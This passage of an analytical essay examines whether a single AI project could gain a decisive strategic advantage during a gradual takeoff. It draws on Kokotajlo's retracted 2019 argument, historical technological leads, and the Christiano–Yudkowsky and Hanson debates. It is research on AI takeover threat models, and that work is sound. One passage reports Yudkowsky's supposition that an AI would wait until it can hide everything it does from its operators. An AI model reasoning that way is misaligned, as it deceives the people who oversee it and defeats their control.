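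Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in about two days, which offers some support for weekly doublings. But for industry to double weekly in the simplified example, machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in about ten days instead of 18 months, including the time to build and install them. Current industrial data can't show whether such machines are possible.

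Weekly doublings would also soon run short of energy. The sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs carries roughly 4,000 times as much energy as people use today. If energy use grew in step with output, twelve weekly doublings, or about three months of growth, would be enough to use all of it. Energy from outside the Earth or more efficient machines could extend the growth. Without them, a leader three months ahead could finish most of its expansion before the follower began its own weekly doublings.

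## Historical evidence on how large a technological lead confers dominance

Military history gives some idea of how far ahead a state must be to defeat everyone else. In 2019, Kokotajlo used it to argue that a lead of between four months and three years could be enough in a continuous takeoff. Even starting from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He has since retracted his account of how a project would build up such a lead, which is a separate question from how much the lead would be worth.

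### The thirty-year claim

Kokotajlo rates the fighting strength of states on the Elo scale used for chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and Poland at least 400 points stronger than Luxembourg. Rating gaps add up, so Germany's odds against Luxembourg would have been at least a hundred to one. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them roughly a 15% chance of winning.

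Kokotajlo also uses the ratings to compare powers from different periods. He guesses that all of 1939 Germany, transported to 1910, would be about 400 points stronger than the entire world of that year. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He says he is not a historian but is fairly confident about this.

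His main evidence is how quickly weapons went out of date. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he means roughly that a single new ship could defeat all the old ones together. He thinks a group of fighters could keep shooting down aircraft 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He also points to colonialism, in which small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly beat much larger empires. In his view, any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't stood in the way.

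Germany's advantage in the thought experiment comes from technology, not size. On standard estimates, its 1939 economy was about a seventh as large as the 1910 world economy.

Kokotajlo then scales the 30 years down to three if progress is ten times faster, and to 0.3 if it is a hundred times faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a similar thought experiment, in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025, including radar, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb, arrive within a decade. At that pace, a one-year lead could put the weapons of 1945 up against those of 1935. But it could also fall in a period when weapons changed much less, so the value of a lead depends on what the leader discovers during it.

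The usual gap between AI developers is at the short end of Kokotajlo's range. A six-month lead equals 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress is 60 times faster than it was then, and a three-month lead only if it is 120 times faster. In his scenario, the lead shrinks to six months midway through takeoff. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years, which implies a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. A speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years.

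The scaling also assumes that conquest speeds up along with research. Germany in 1910 would have had years to conquer the world before anyone caught up, while a project with a lead of 0.3 years would have under four months. If armies still move and factories still produce at roughly today's pace, the project might run out of time to win even with its technological advantage intact.

### Tanks without fuel

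One reader objected that 1939 Germany, if moved to 1910, would soon have collapsed as a military power because its army depended on trade and supply networks that didn't exist yet. Germany began the war without enough fuel and munitions to complete its conquests, and the factories and refineries of 1910 couldn't have supplied the rest in sufficient quantity or quality. Its tanks would have quickly defeated any European army they reached, but they would have run out of fuel.

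Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered Western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its economy within a year or two and continued from there. When the reader pressed the point about fuel and steel, Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right. Neither calculated how long the stocks would have lasted, so the thought experiment remains a guess. The objection does show why a single rating suits a state less well than a chess player, since an army's strength depends much more on where it fights and what supplies it can get there.

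Wars across a large technological gap have had mixed results. The Gulf War of 1991, which the US-led coalition won with a lead of 20 to 30 years, fits Kokotajlo's claim well, although the coalition was only trying to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The war in Afghanistan fits it badly. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the heavy weapons in the country came from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The Americans overthrew the Taliban government within months, but their superior technology did not give them lasting control of the country, which the Taliban retook in 2021.

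### Britain's machinery

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself. According to summaries in the Gazette, the government's official journal, a 1750 law made it a crime to persuade skilled workers in textiles, metals or clockmaking to leave for a foreign country, and further laws between 1774 and 1786 banned the export of machines and tools for the cotton, steel and iron industries, including parts, models and plans. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage attributed the bans to fear that foreigners would use the improved machines to compete with British manufacturers.

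The laws at most delayed rivals. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. A mill near Düsseldorf was using his methods by 1784. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in England and left in 1789, had machines spinning in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Britain's lead in this technology was about 13 years over Germany and 19 over the United States.

British imports of raw cotton rose from roughly seven million pounds a year in the late 1770s to 56 million in 1800, which is three doublings in a little over 20 years. Measured by the cotton industry's growth, the lead was about two or three doublings.

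Britain's lead in cotton made it rich, but didn't allow it to defeat its rivals alone. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, when that lead was near its height, and won only with the help of Austria, Prussia and Russia. Cotton machinery brought in money for armies and ships but didn't make them much better at fighting.

The bans also became harder to enforce as the industry grew. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, the government body that coordinated the bans, to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. When Parliament set up a committee on the matter in 1824, William Huskisson and other statesmen influenced by Adam Smith were ready to repeal the emigration laws, which they considered unjust. Workers became free to leave that year, but most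 machinery exports remained restricted. In an 1826 Commons debate (UK Parliament, *Exportation of machinery*), one member complained that manufacturers couldn't fill orders worth £20,000 while the most skilled machine-makers left daily to build the same machines abroad. The last restrictions ended in 1843.

Sytsma attributes the loss of Britain's machinery lead to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. Kokotajlo's explanation is that a whole economy leaks far more knowledge than an AI project would. This is reasonable, since thousands of workers knew how to build a spinning frame and any of them could take that knowledge abroad. But Britain never had a 30-year lead, so the case is better evidence about how hard it is to keep a lead than about what a lead that long would have been worth.

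### Warships

Naval history supports Kokotajlo's point about how fast weapons can become obsolete. On 8 March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon and survived their fire. But the Union ironclad *Monitor* arrived that night and fought the *Virginia* to a draw the next day.

The great powers caught up almost as quickly. France's *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, entered service in August 1860. Britain's *Warrior*, which was larger and had an iron hull, followed a year later, before France had finished a second ironclad. France's lead was too short for its ironclad fleet to double once, and Britain had more shipyards and more iron.

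Britain took the lead next with HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in December 1906. The ship was faster than any existing battleship and carried ten heavy guns where most had four. Germany had its first comparable ship in October 1909, just under three years later. By then Britain had about four dreadnought battleships, two doublings from the first. Britain stayed ahead, but in 1914 Germany had roughly two dreadnoughts for every three British ones. The new design had also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships, its main advantage over Germany, less valuable.

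*Dreadnought* alone probably could not have defeated all the older battleships together. It carried about 80 shells for each heavy gun, or 800 in all. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 3% of heavy shells hit their targets. At that rate, *Dreadnought* would have scored about 24 hits before running out, far too few to sink the dozens of older battleships in the world's navies. Britain needed many such ships to use its advantage against every rival, and each took about two years to build. Rivals could see them under construction and start building their own.

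### The American atomic monopoly

Situational Awareness predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. Of the three cases, the American monopoly is the closest to a single project having a weapon that nobody else could match.

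The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. Kokotajlo takes the four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bombs as evidence that a leader can stay ahead despite espionage. But much of the delay came from finding uranium and building reactors to make plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor didn't start until 1948. A rival that stole a finished AI model would need chips to run it, but might already have them.

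The American stockpile grew from two atomic bombs at the end of 1945 to about 170 in 1949, more than six doublings, while the Soviet Union had none. Yet during those years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

One reason is that the stockpile was small for most of the monopoly. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but wouldn't by itself bring about a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe. If the monopoly had lasted until 1953, the United States would have had more than a thousand bombs, and the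 estimate would have been very different. Most of the advantage came near the end, as it would with a lead on an accelerating curve.

The other reason is that American leaders didn't want to start such a war, though some people urged it. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of posts mostly from a 2008 argument between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist James Miller recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. A state can hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it, so American restraint alone can't prove that the United States lacked one. The 1949 estimate is better evidence that the United States lacked such an advantage, at least for most of the four years.

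### How many doublings these leads contained

The table compares each lead with the growth of the whole economy at the time. The doubling times are rough, and the last row is Kokotajlo's thought experiment.

| Lead | Length | Time for output to double | Lead in doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton spinning | 13 to 19 years | about 60 years (Britain) | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| French ironclad | 1 year | about 35 years (Britain) | 0.03 |
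| British dreadnought | just under 3 years | about 37 years (Britain) | 0.08 |
| American atomic bomb | 4 years | about 15 years (world) | 0.3 |
| 1939 Germany in 1910 | 29 years | about 38 years (world) | 0.8 |

None of the historical leads lasted even half a doubling of output. The dispute about takeoff concerns leads of several doublings, and history contains no example of one. The fact that much smaller leads failed to confer dominance therefore doesn't show that a lead of several doublings would fail too.

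The world economy grew by less than one doubling over Kokotajlo's 30 years. If he is right about 1910, a project might need to be only about one economic doubling ahead of the rest of the world, much less than the eightfold advantage in the earlier example. A three-month lead would then be dangerous if world output doubled every three months. But his evidence for this threshold is an imaginary war, and it rests on military technology, which may advance much more or much less during an AI-driven doubling than it did between 1910 and 1939.

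### Hanson's pattern of shrinking advantages

Hanson uses a longer stretch of history to argue that being first has come to matter less. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he counts perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. *Flexible Law Wins* adds that in the transitions to farming and industry, doubling times fell by a factor of more than 150 within a quarter of the previous doubling time. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so a similar transition would take around five years and end with doublings every few weeks. In a later version of the argument, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the change takes about a decade and leads to doublings every few months or faster.

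But Hanson thinks each transition gave its early adopters a smaller advantage than the one before. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other, and humans left other primates far behind. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller advantages over their neighbours.

Hanson suggests three reasons. If a head start lasts for a fixed share of a doubling, it now covers fewer generations, which leaves less time for the first group to outgrow the others. People can also learn a new method from those who have it, whereas earlier forms of life could only lose out to them. And trade makes it harder for one group to displace another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, because the whole region industrialised together. Hanson considers the first reason less reliable than the others, since generation times can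 change.

He concludes that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Western Europe gained much more over the rest of the world than Britain did over Western Europe, and European states later ruled much of the world. An AI transition that followed the same pattern could leave several leading developers evenly matched and everyone else far behind.

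In the 2008 debate, Hanson cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as an example of a head start that brought little advantage. Engelbart wanted to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

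Yudkowsky replied that past trends are a poor guide when the causes behind them change. Human brains worked in much the same way throughout the farming and industrial transitions, and an AI that redesigns itself would remove that constant. He expected people to disagree endlessly about which past events counted as similar. Hanson gave a 25–50% chance that his series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky had no track record to offer for the causal reasoning he preferred, because he couldn't think of a historical case in which it had competed with extrapolation.

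Hanson thought the leads were smaller mainly because information spread, but a reader of his essay replied that an AI developer can keep its code on its own servers, whereas farming and industrial methods are easy to copy once people see them. Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, noted that companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for months or longer. He argued that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union partly because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but that it kept its secrets from Nazi Germany more successfully.

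This reply is probably the strongest objection to Hanson's argument, because it accepts his explanation of the pattern but denies that it applies to AI. Keeping a secret for six months would have made little difference to the spread of farming, but AI capability could double six times in that period if it doubled every month. Hanson answered that AI projects would still leak far more to one another than humans ever did to chimpanzees. Rival developers can understand each other's work, so the comparison with farmers and industrialists is fair on ability to learn, though weaker on speed.

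Hanson discussed a race to build computer emulations of human brains, and doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. A year would be an enormous lead in an economy that doubled every month. But he expected growth to reach that pace only after emulations had become cheap and widespread, by which time competitors would have had a chance to catch up.

Kokotajlo and Hanson therefore differ most over what happens to the lead as growth speeds up. The cotton and atomic leads each lasted about a quarter of an economic doubling. If that share stayed the same when output doubled every month, the leader would be about a week ahead and have only about 19% more output than the follower. If the lead stayed at three months, the leader would be three doublings ahead, provided growth had been that fast throughout those months. The warship leads were much shorter relative to economic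 growth, so the historical cases don't suggest a fixed share. How long followers took to copy a leader seems to have depended more on what they had to learn and build.

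## Whether a leading project can keep its lead by hoarding discoveries

Even if a lead of three years or less would be enough for dominance in a fast takeoff, a project still has to build that lead and keep it. In a 2014 guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano gave a reason to doubt that a small group could do this. Even with better technology, a small group usually does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so bigger groups overtake it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

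In the second half of his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo responds to people who had told him that no project could take over the world unless it was already innovating faster than everyone else combined. He argues that a project can use other people's discoveries as well as its own, so if it keeps its own secret, it can be ahead of everyone while doing only a small part of the research.

### How a hoard builds up

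In Kokotajlo's model, many projects discover ideas, each at its own rate. A project can publish or hoard each idea it discovers, and can use all the public ideas plus its own secrets. Since everyone has the public ideas, the project with the most usable ideas is the one with the most secrets.

Suppose there are twenty projects. The leader finds 100 ideas a year and hoards them all. The other nineteen find 80 each and publish them, for a total of 1,520 a year. After three years, the others can use 4,560 new ideas and the leader can use 4,860. The leader has done about 6% of the research, yet it is ahead of everyone, and its lead grows by 100 ideas each year. A rival that found 120 ideas a year and published them would still be behind, even though it was better at research.

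The example assumes fixed discovery rates. Kokotajlo pointed out that in an intelligence explosion, a project that could use more ideas would make discoveries faster, and he expected this to widen the gap very quickly. The effect would start small in the example, because after three years the leader can use only about 7% more new ideas than the others.

The model also leaves out the ways secrets get out. Kokotajlo named leaks, spies and the sale of products that others can copy, and argued that none of these would speed up as much as research. Even if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, people would not change, and they would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. He therefore expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common. He wasn't particularly confident, because AI could help either the spies or the people guarding against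 them.

He thought a leading project could survive without sales for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He cited DeepMind, which he said had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Christiano objected that in a booming economy, a project that sells nothing would soon be poor compared with projects that sell something.

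Rivals might also pool their discoveries and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be harder to form in AI research than in trade, because progress in AI depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project, so one project could still end up with a decisive advantage. This second reply is weaker, because if the coalition includes most of the world's developers, its victory is hardly what people fear when they worry about a single winner. Kokotajlo partly conceded this, but expected only a few people to control even a broad coalition.

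Kokotajlo draws on this model and the historical cases to estimate at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff. The figure is a personal judgement, since the model contains no probabilities and he described the essay as an argument by analogy.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

In January 2021, Kokotajlo retracted a key part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in clock time. Many readers had criticized this part, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed the mistake.

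Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the follower needs three years to reach the leader's current level. If research speeds up until the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, it needs less than four months. The leader hasn't leaked anything or slowed down, but it would now need 3,000 secrets to be three years ahead. Likewise, in the example with twenty projects, the leader has 300 secrets after three years of perfect secrecy, which equal about ten weeks of everyone else's discoveries.

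Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, with one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. If most ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind that provides 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance then grows only a little while both cars end up going much faster, so the second car ends up far less than three seconds behind.

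The table gives figures for the two cases. The leader starts with 600 usable ideas and the follower with 300. The follower's stock doubles every three years, so it starts three years behind and gains an average of 100 ideas a year over the first three years. In the private case, both projects use only their own discoveries, which they make in proportion to their stock of usable ideas. In the public case, the follower grows just as fast but gets 90% of its new ideas from research that the leader can also use.

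| | At the start | Ten years later, all progress private | Ten years later, progress mostly public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower can use | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ideas the leader can use | 600 | 6,000 | 3,380 |
| Lead in ideas | 300 | 3,000 | 380 |
| Lead in clock time | 3 years | 3 years | 6 months |
| Leader's multiple of the follower | 2 | 2 | 1.13 |

When all progress is private, the clock-time lead stays constant, and so does the leader's multiple, because growth here is exponential. When most progress is public, the lead in ideas stays roughly constant, and the clock-time lead shrinks almost as fast as research speeds up.

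Public research allows a small project that hoards its discoveries to stay in front without doing most of the work, but it also helps the project's followers keep up. If everybody hoarded, the followers would lose that help, but the project would have to make every discovery itself. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that complete secrecy would strongly favour large groups, unless the design that works is extremely simple. A group twice as large would have more than twice the chance of winning. If everyone published and the winner was whoever added one last insight, a group's chances would be roughly proportional to its size. A small project is therefore least likely to get ahead when everyone hoards, which is also when a lead would last longest.

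Before he noticed the mistake, Kokotajlo had thought that a lead was more likely to lengthen than shorten. The factors he had listed for shortening were leaks and the income a project gives up by not selling its innovations. For lengthening, he had listed the exclusive use of its secrets, lobbying for regulations that keep competitors out, and a known leader's ability to attract talent and investment more easily. He also mentioned snowball effects, such as a popular product bringing in more data. After noticing the mistake, he added that leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up, and thought the factors that lengthen a lead would have to be "very strong indeed" to make up for this.

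Some of those factors also conflict with secrecy. Bostrom notes that AI researchers like to publish because it shows future employers what they can do, so a lab that hoards its discoveries may struggle to hire the best ones. This would matter less once AI systems did most of the research. A project also can't collect data from millions of users without releasing a product, which gives rivals something to study. Sytsma's RAND report describes a lead that grows through wide deployment of AI and reinvestment of the gains.

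### Whether the mistake matters

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate depends on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. If so, a shrinking lead in time might be harmless. A secret that makes a weapon twice as accurate does so whether rivals are four months or three years from discovering it, although its owner has less time to use it when rivals are closer.

Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that dominance depends on the lead in clock time, but also that the necessary lead gets shorter as progress speeds up. He suspected that a better model would tie dominance to the lead in ideas. He said it would help confirm such a model if data showed that the number of years needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

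His two assumptions together already come close to that model. He had argued that a 30-year lead was enough for dominance at the pace of the industrial era. At 100 ideas a year, that lead amounts to 3,000 ideas, as does a lead of three years at 1,000 ideas a year or 0.3 years at 10,000. He was in effect assuming that dominance takes 3,000 secret ideas, however fast research is going.

On this measure, a hoard of 300 ideas is no less useful when research speeds up, but the 2019 argument's mistake still matters because the leader needs ten times as many. That argument started from a lead of up to three years, which is fairly common in technology today, and assumed that the lead could still be about as long once progress was at least ten times as fast. This requires the hoard to grow from 300 ideas to 3,000. In the table, the leader reaches 3,000 if all progress is private, but only 380 if progress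 is mostly public. Kokotajlo made the same point when he wrote that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario is less cautious than it sounds. The lead narrows from a year to six months, but those six months are supposed to be worth at least 15 years of industrial-era progress. If research was still moving at about the industrial-era pace when the leader was a year ahead, its hoard of discoveries would have to grow at least 15-fold while its lead in months shrank.

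If dominance depends on the ratio of the leader's ideas to the follower's, the mistake is even more damaging. In the public case, the leader goes from having twice as many ideas as the follower to having 13% more. Kokotajlo's evidence can't settle which measure is right. He thought it plausible that a 30-year lead was too short for dominance during much of human history but long enough once industrialisation had begun. If so, the necessary lead has shortened, but not necessarily in proportion to the pace of discovery. Percentage growth also rose with industrialisation, so the same history would fit a fixed ratio being enough for dominance.

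Counting ideas also wrongly treats them all as equally important. Another reader suggested that progress on a new capability comes in a burst, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Developers with different strengths would then have their bursts at different times, and one of them might get far ahead in something crucial. Kokotajlo agreed to some extent. He thought the bursts might average out into fairly even progress for everyone if taking over the world requires many capabilities, but he wasn't sure. If a single capability is enough, even a small hoard of ideas could be very valuable.

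One reader defended the original essay by saying that its central claim, that a soft takeoff *can* lead to a decisive advantage, was still true. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought that the argument for it now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely research is distributed, the more strongly the automatic shortening works against any single leader. This seems right. A decisive advantage is still possible, but the 30% estimate has lost much of its support, and Kokotajlo didn't offer a new one. He also said he was confused, because his corrected model made sudden shifts of power look unlikely, but he believed history contained many of them.

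The argument about leaks is stronger. If research speeds up and leaks don't, a project can hoard more discoveries before they leak. Kokotajlo thought this probably made a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations, but he didn't know whether it was enough to offset the automatic shortening.

A simple calculation suggests how much hoarding could help. Suppose the leader makes 10% of all discoveries, the other projects publish everything, and each of the leader's secrets lasts three years on average before somebody leaks it or finds it independently. If the world produces 100 ideas a year, the leader finds ten of them and its hoard settles at 30, which puts it 0.3 years ahead. At 1,000 ideas a year, the hoard settles at 300 and the lead is still 0.3 years. But if rivals also rediscover the leader's secrets ten times as fast, the hoard stays at 30 and the lead falls to about eleven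 days.

In this example, the lead a project can sustain equals its share of all research multiplied by how long it keeps its discoveries secret. Slow leaks can therefore stop a lead from shrinking, but they can't make a small project's lead long. A project doing 10% of the research would have to keep its discoveries secret for 30 years to stay three years ahead.

### One company with 30% of the research

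Kokotajlo still expected a decisive advantage in one case, where research is so unevenly distributed that a single company does 30% of the strategically important work. He thought that having this share at the beginning of a multi-year takeoff "would probably be enough". This share is unrelated to his earlier 30% probability.

This example again assumes that dominance takes a lead of 3,000 ideas. A company that does 30% of the research and never loses a secret will have a hoard that large once the world has produced 10,000 new ideas. The table shows how long this takes for companies of different sizes that start with no secrets, if the pace of research and each company's share stay constant.

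| Company's share of research | At 10 times the old pace (1,000 ideas a year) | At 100 times the old pace (10,000 ideas a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 years | 30 years |
| 10% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 1 year |

In a takeoff that lasts a few years, Kokotajlo's condition therefore looks sufficient near the top of his range of speeds but not near the bottom. To sustain the lead it needs, the company would also have to keep its secrets for about a year at the higher speed and about ten years at the lower one.

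Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic about the company. It might start with a hoard of discoveries. It should also make discoveries faster than its rivals because it can use more ideas, so its share might rise above 30%. Leaks to rivals and their independent discoveries would reduce its advantage.

The company might struggle most to reach 30% in the first place. The 30% is its share of all strategically relevant research, which could include weapons, manufacturing and energy as well as AI. One company could plausibly do that much if AI systems running on its own chips came to do most research in all these fields. Such a takeoff could still be gradual, but it would be far more concentrated than the Industrial Revolution, in which no firm did close to 30% of the inventing.

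## How proponents of slow takeoff have answered

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo borrowed Christiano's picture of the future, in which the Industrial Revolution happens again 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project could still end up dominant. Christiano disagreed in the comments. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. In these exchanges, Christiano accepts that a short lead could become very valuable, but he mostly doubts that any one project could get such a lead.

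### Aeroplanes thirty years early

Christiano grants that a 12-month lead might be decisive in a takeoff this fast, but he thinks getting one would be about as hard as having aeroplanes 30 years early.

Most of what makes an invention possible comes from other people, so a project far ahead of everyone else has to do their work too. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903. Anyone trying to do the same in 1873 would have had to invent much more than an aeroplane, because Nikolaus Otto didn't build his four-stroke engine until 1876 and Otto Lilienthal, whose glider flights the Wrights studied, didn't start flying until 1891. An AI project a year ahead in a fast takeoff would similarly need tools and methods that nobody else would have for another year. Kokotajlo came close to this conclusion himself when he corrected his argument in 2021.

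Yudkowsky thinks that new technologies very often start as unprecedented prototypes in the middle of large fields. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with everyone working on better ways to travel, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of all military research. He thinks Christiano assumes a world without what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are things that people could find out but few have. In such a world, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

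The Wrights were only about three years ahead of Alberto Santos-Dumont, who made powered flights in Paris in late 1906. If progress were 30 times faster, a similar lead would last about five weeks. Yudkowsky's examples show that a small team can get ahead of a large field, but a 30-year lead would be much more unusual.

Christiano also expects AI to be a far more crowded field than aviation was in 1903. He told Yudkowsky that big leaps, such as the one DeepMind's AlphaGo made in Go, happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI is close to transforming the world, and that investment would leave fewer easy wins. He acknowledged that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

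Yudkowsky answered that heavy investment doesn't always prevent a lead. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had an advantage that none of its rivals shared, though they were spending billions, and Intel had one before it. This objection is compatible with continuous progress, since chips have improved fairly steadily for decades.

They also discussed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Christiano guessed that its lead wouldn't last and that competitors such as Google would force its prices down. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 62% in the year to January 2021 to about 75% in the year to January 2025. A leader can evidently stay ahead for years in a fast-growing industry. But Nvidia did it by selling chips to nearly everyone, which is very different from keeping a technology to itself.

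### What an earlier system could have done

Christiano's second answer is that rivals will have nearly equivalent systems. In the 2021 chat, he said that if the final system could "foom" in a day, meaning improve itself until it was overwhelmingly powerful, then a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. He similarly said that AI should overtake people at AI research when it is about as fast as they are, well before it can double its capability in ten seconds.

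In his 2018 essay, Christiano applied the same reasoning to money and weapons. He argued that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform the world. The earlier project would then have made enormous profits for six months. If the later AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the earlier one would bring a large military advantage, which its owners could use to take what the later project had.

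Yudkowsky had responded to that passage a few hours before Christiano made the remark about a day and a month. He wrote that the AI that wins is the one that has improved itself and developed nanotechnology, and that the technology of six months earlier would not have delivered 95% of that result. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. Similarly, an AI has reason to wait if it can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators, but can act if it can hide everything.

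Yudkowsky rejects continuity here, or at least the idea that smooth progress in technology leads to smooth progress in what it can do. If he is right, the last step could be decisive no matter how long the earlier doublings took. But his reply doesn't settle what a lead would be worth in a continuous takeoff.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions whether such a gap is likely in AI research. Interns do much of the work in some laboratories but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so some levels of ability are enough for two-thirds of the research but not all of it. An AI could pass through these levels too.

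The same article has an example in which progress is smooth but its effects are sudden. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. When the leader's AI reaches 200, a follower six months behind has an AI with an IQ of about 115. The leader's AI has less than twice the IQ of the follower's, but for six months it might be the only one able to transform society. A threshold like this can make a lead valuable even when doublings are fairly long.

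Even without thresholds, the leader keeps an advantage under Christiano's argument about earlier systems, but the contest would be decided earlier, when systems are slower. Suppose a leader builds the first AI that could go foom in a month, and a rival is six months behind on the same hyperbolic curve. Suppose also that an AI with half the capability needs twice as long, and that both start at the same time. If the leader's next doubling of capability would ordinarily take a year, the rival's AI needs about 38 days, and the leader finishes only about a week earlier. If the next doubling would take a month, the rival's AI needs four months, and the leader finishes three months earlier.

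Christiano expects something closer to the first case. He thinks when AI's output in a field catches up with people's, AI will take about a year to become twice as useful, rather than a few weeks. His answer therefore depends on doublings still being long when AI first becomes powerful enough to decide the outcome.

### Selling and hoarding

Christiano thought that Kokotajlo's hoarding model left out trade. Companies constantly pay to use one another's private technology, and the seller spends the money on developing more. A project that sells nothing gives up this income, so it can afford less computing power and gradually falls behind. This would be true even if every idea were public, because research also needs physical equipment.

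He added that if a project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world in the ordinary way, by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this because he thought such a successful company would attract attention, and that governments would tax or nationalise it or others would copy it.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suspected that in a boom the investors and parent companies Kokotajlo was counting on couldn't keep funding a hoarder that had no sales. If AI made the economy grow that fast, at least a tenth of the world's output would probably go into AI research, and even Google couldn't match that for long without revenue from its own research. Kokotajlo thought this was a good point. Investors who could afford a leading project one year might be poor the next, compared with those who had put their money into the boom.

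He then suggested that a government could pay for the hoarding by taxing the whole AI industry to fund a secret project. The project could use all the public research as well as its own, and its budget would grow with the industry. Companies would struggle to outcompete it because their taxes would be funding it. This seems to solve the funding problem well, but the project would no longer be an ordinary company.

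Dai also suggested that a company could sell what its AI does without revealing how it works. Google has long done this with its search engine, and AI developers do it when they sell access to a model that stays on their own servers. Rivals can still learn something by studying the model's answers. But if the method stays secret, the company gets both the income and most of the benefit of hoarding. Christiano's objection then applies only to projects that refuse to sell anything.

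Another commenter argued that the choice depends only on whether releasing one unit of research brings in enough resources to do more than one further unit. It might not if customers keep most of the benefit or if money can't buy faster progress. For example, top researchers might be committed to a particular project, or chip owners might refuse to sell.

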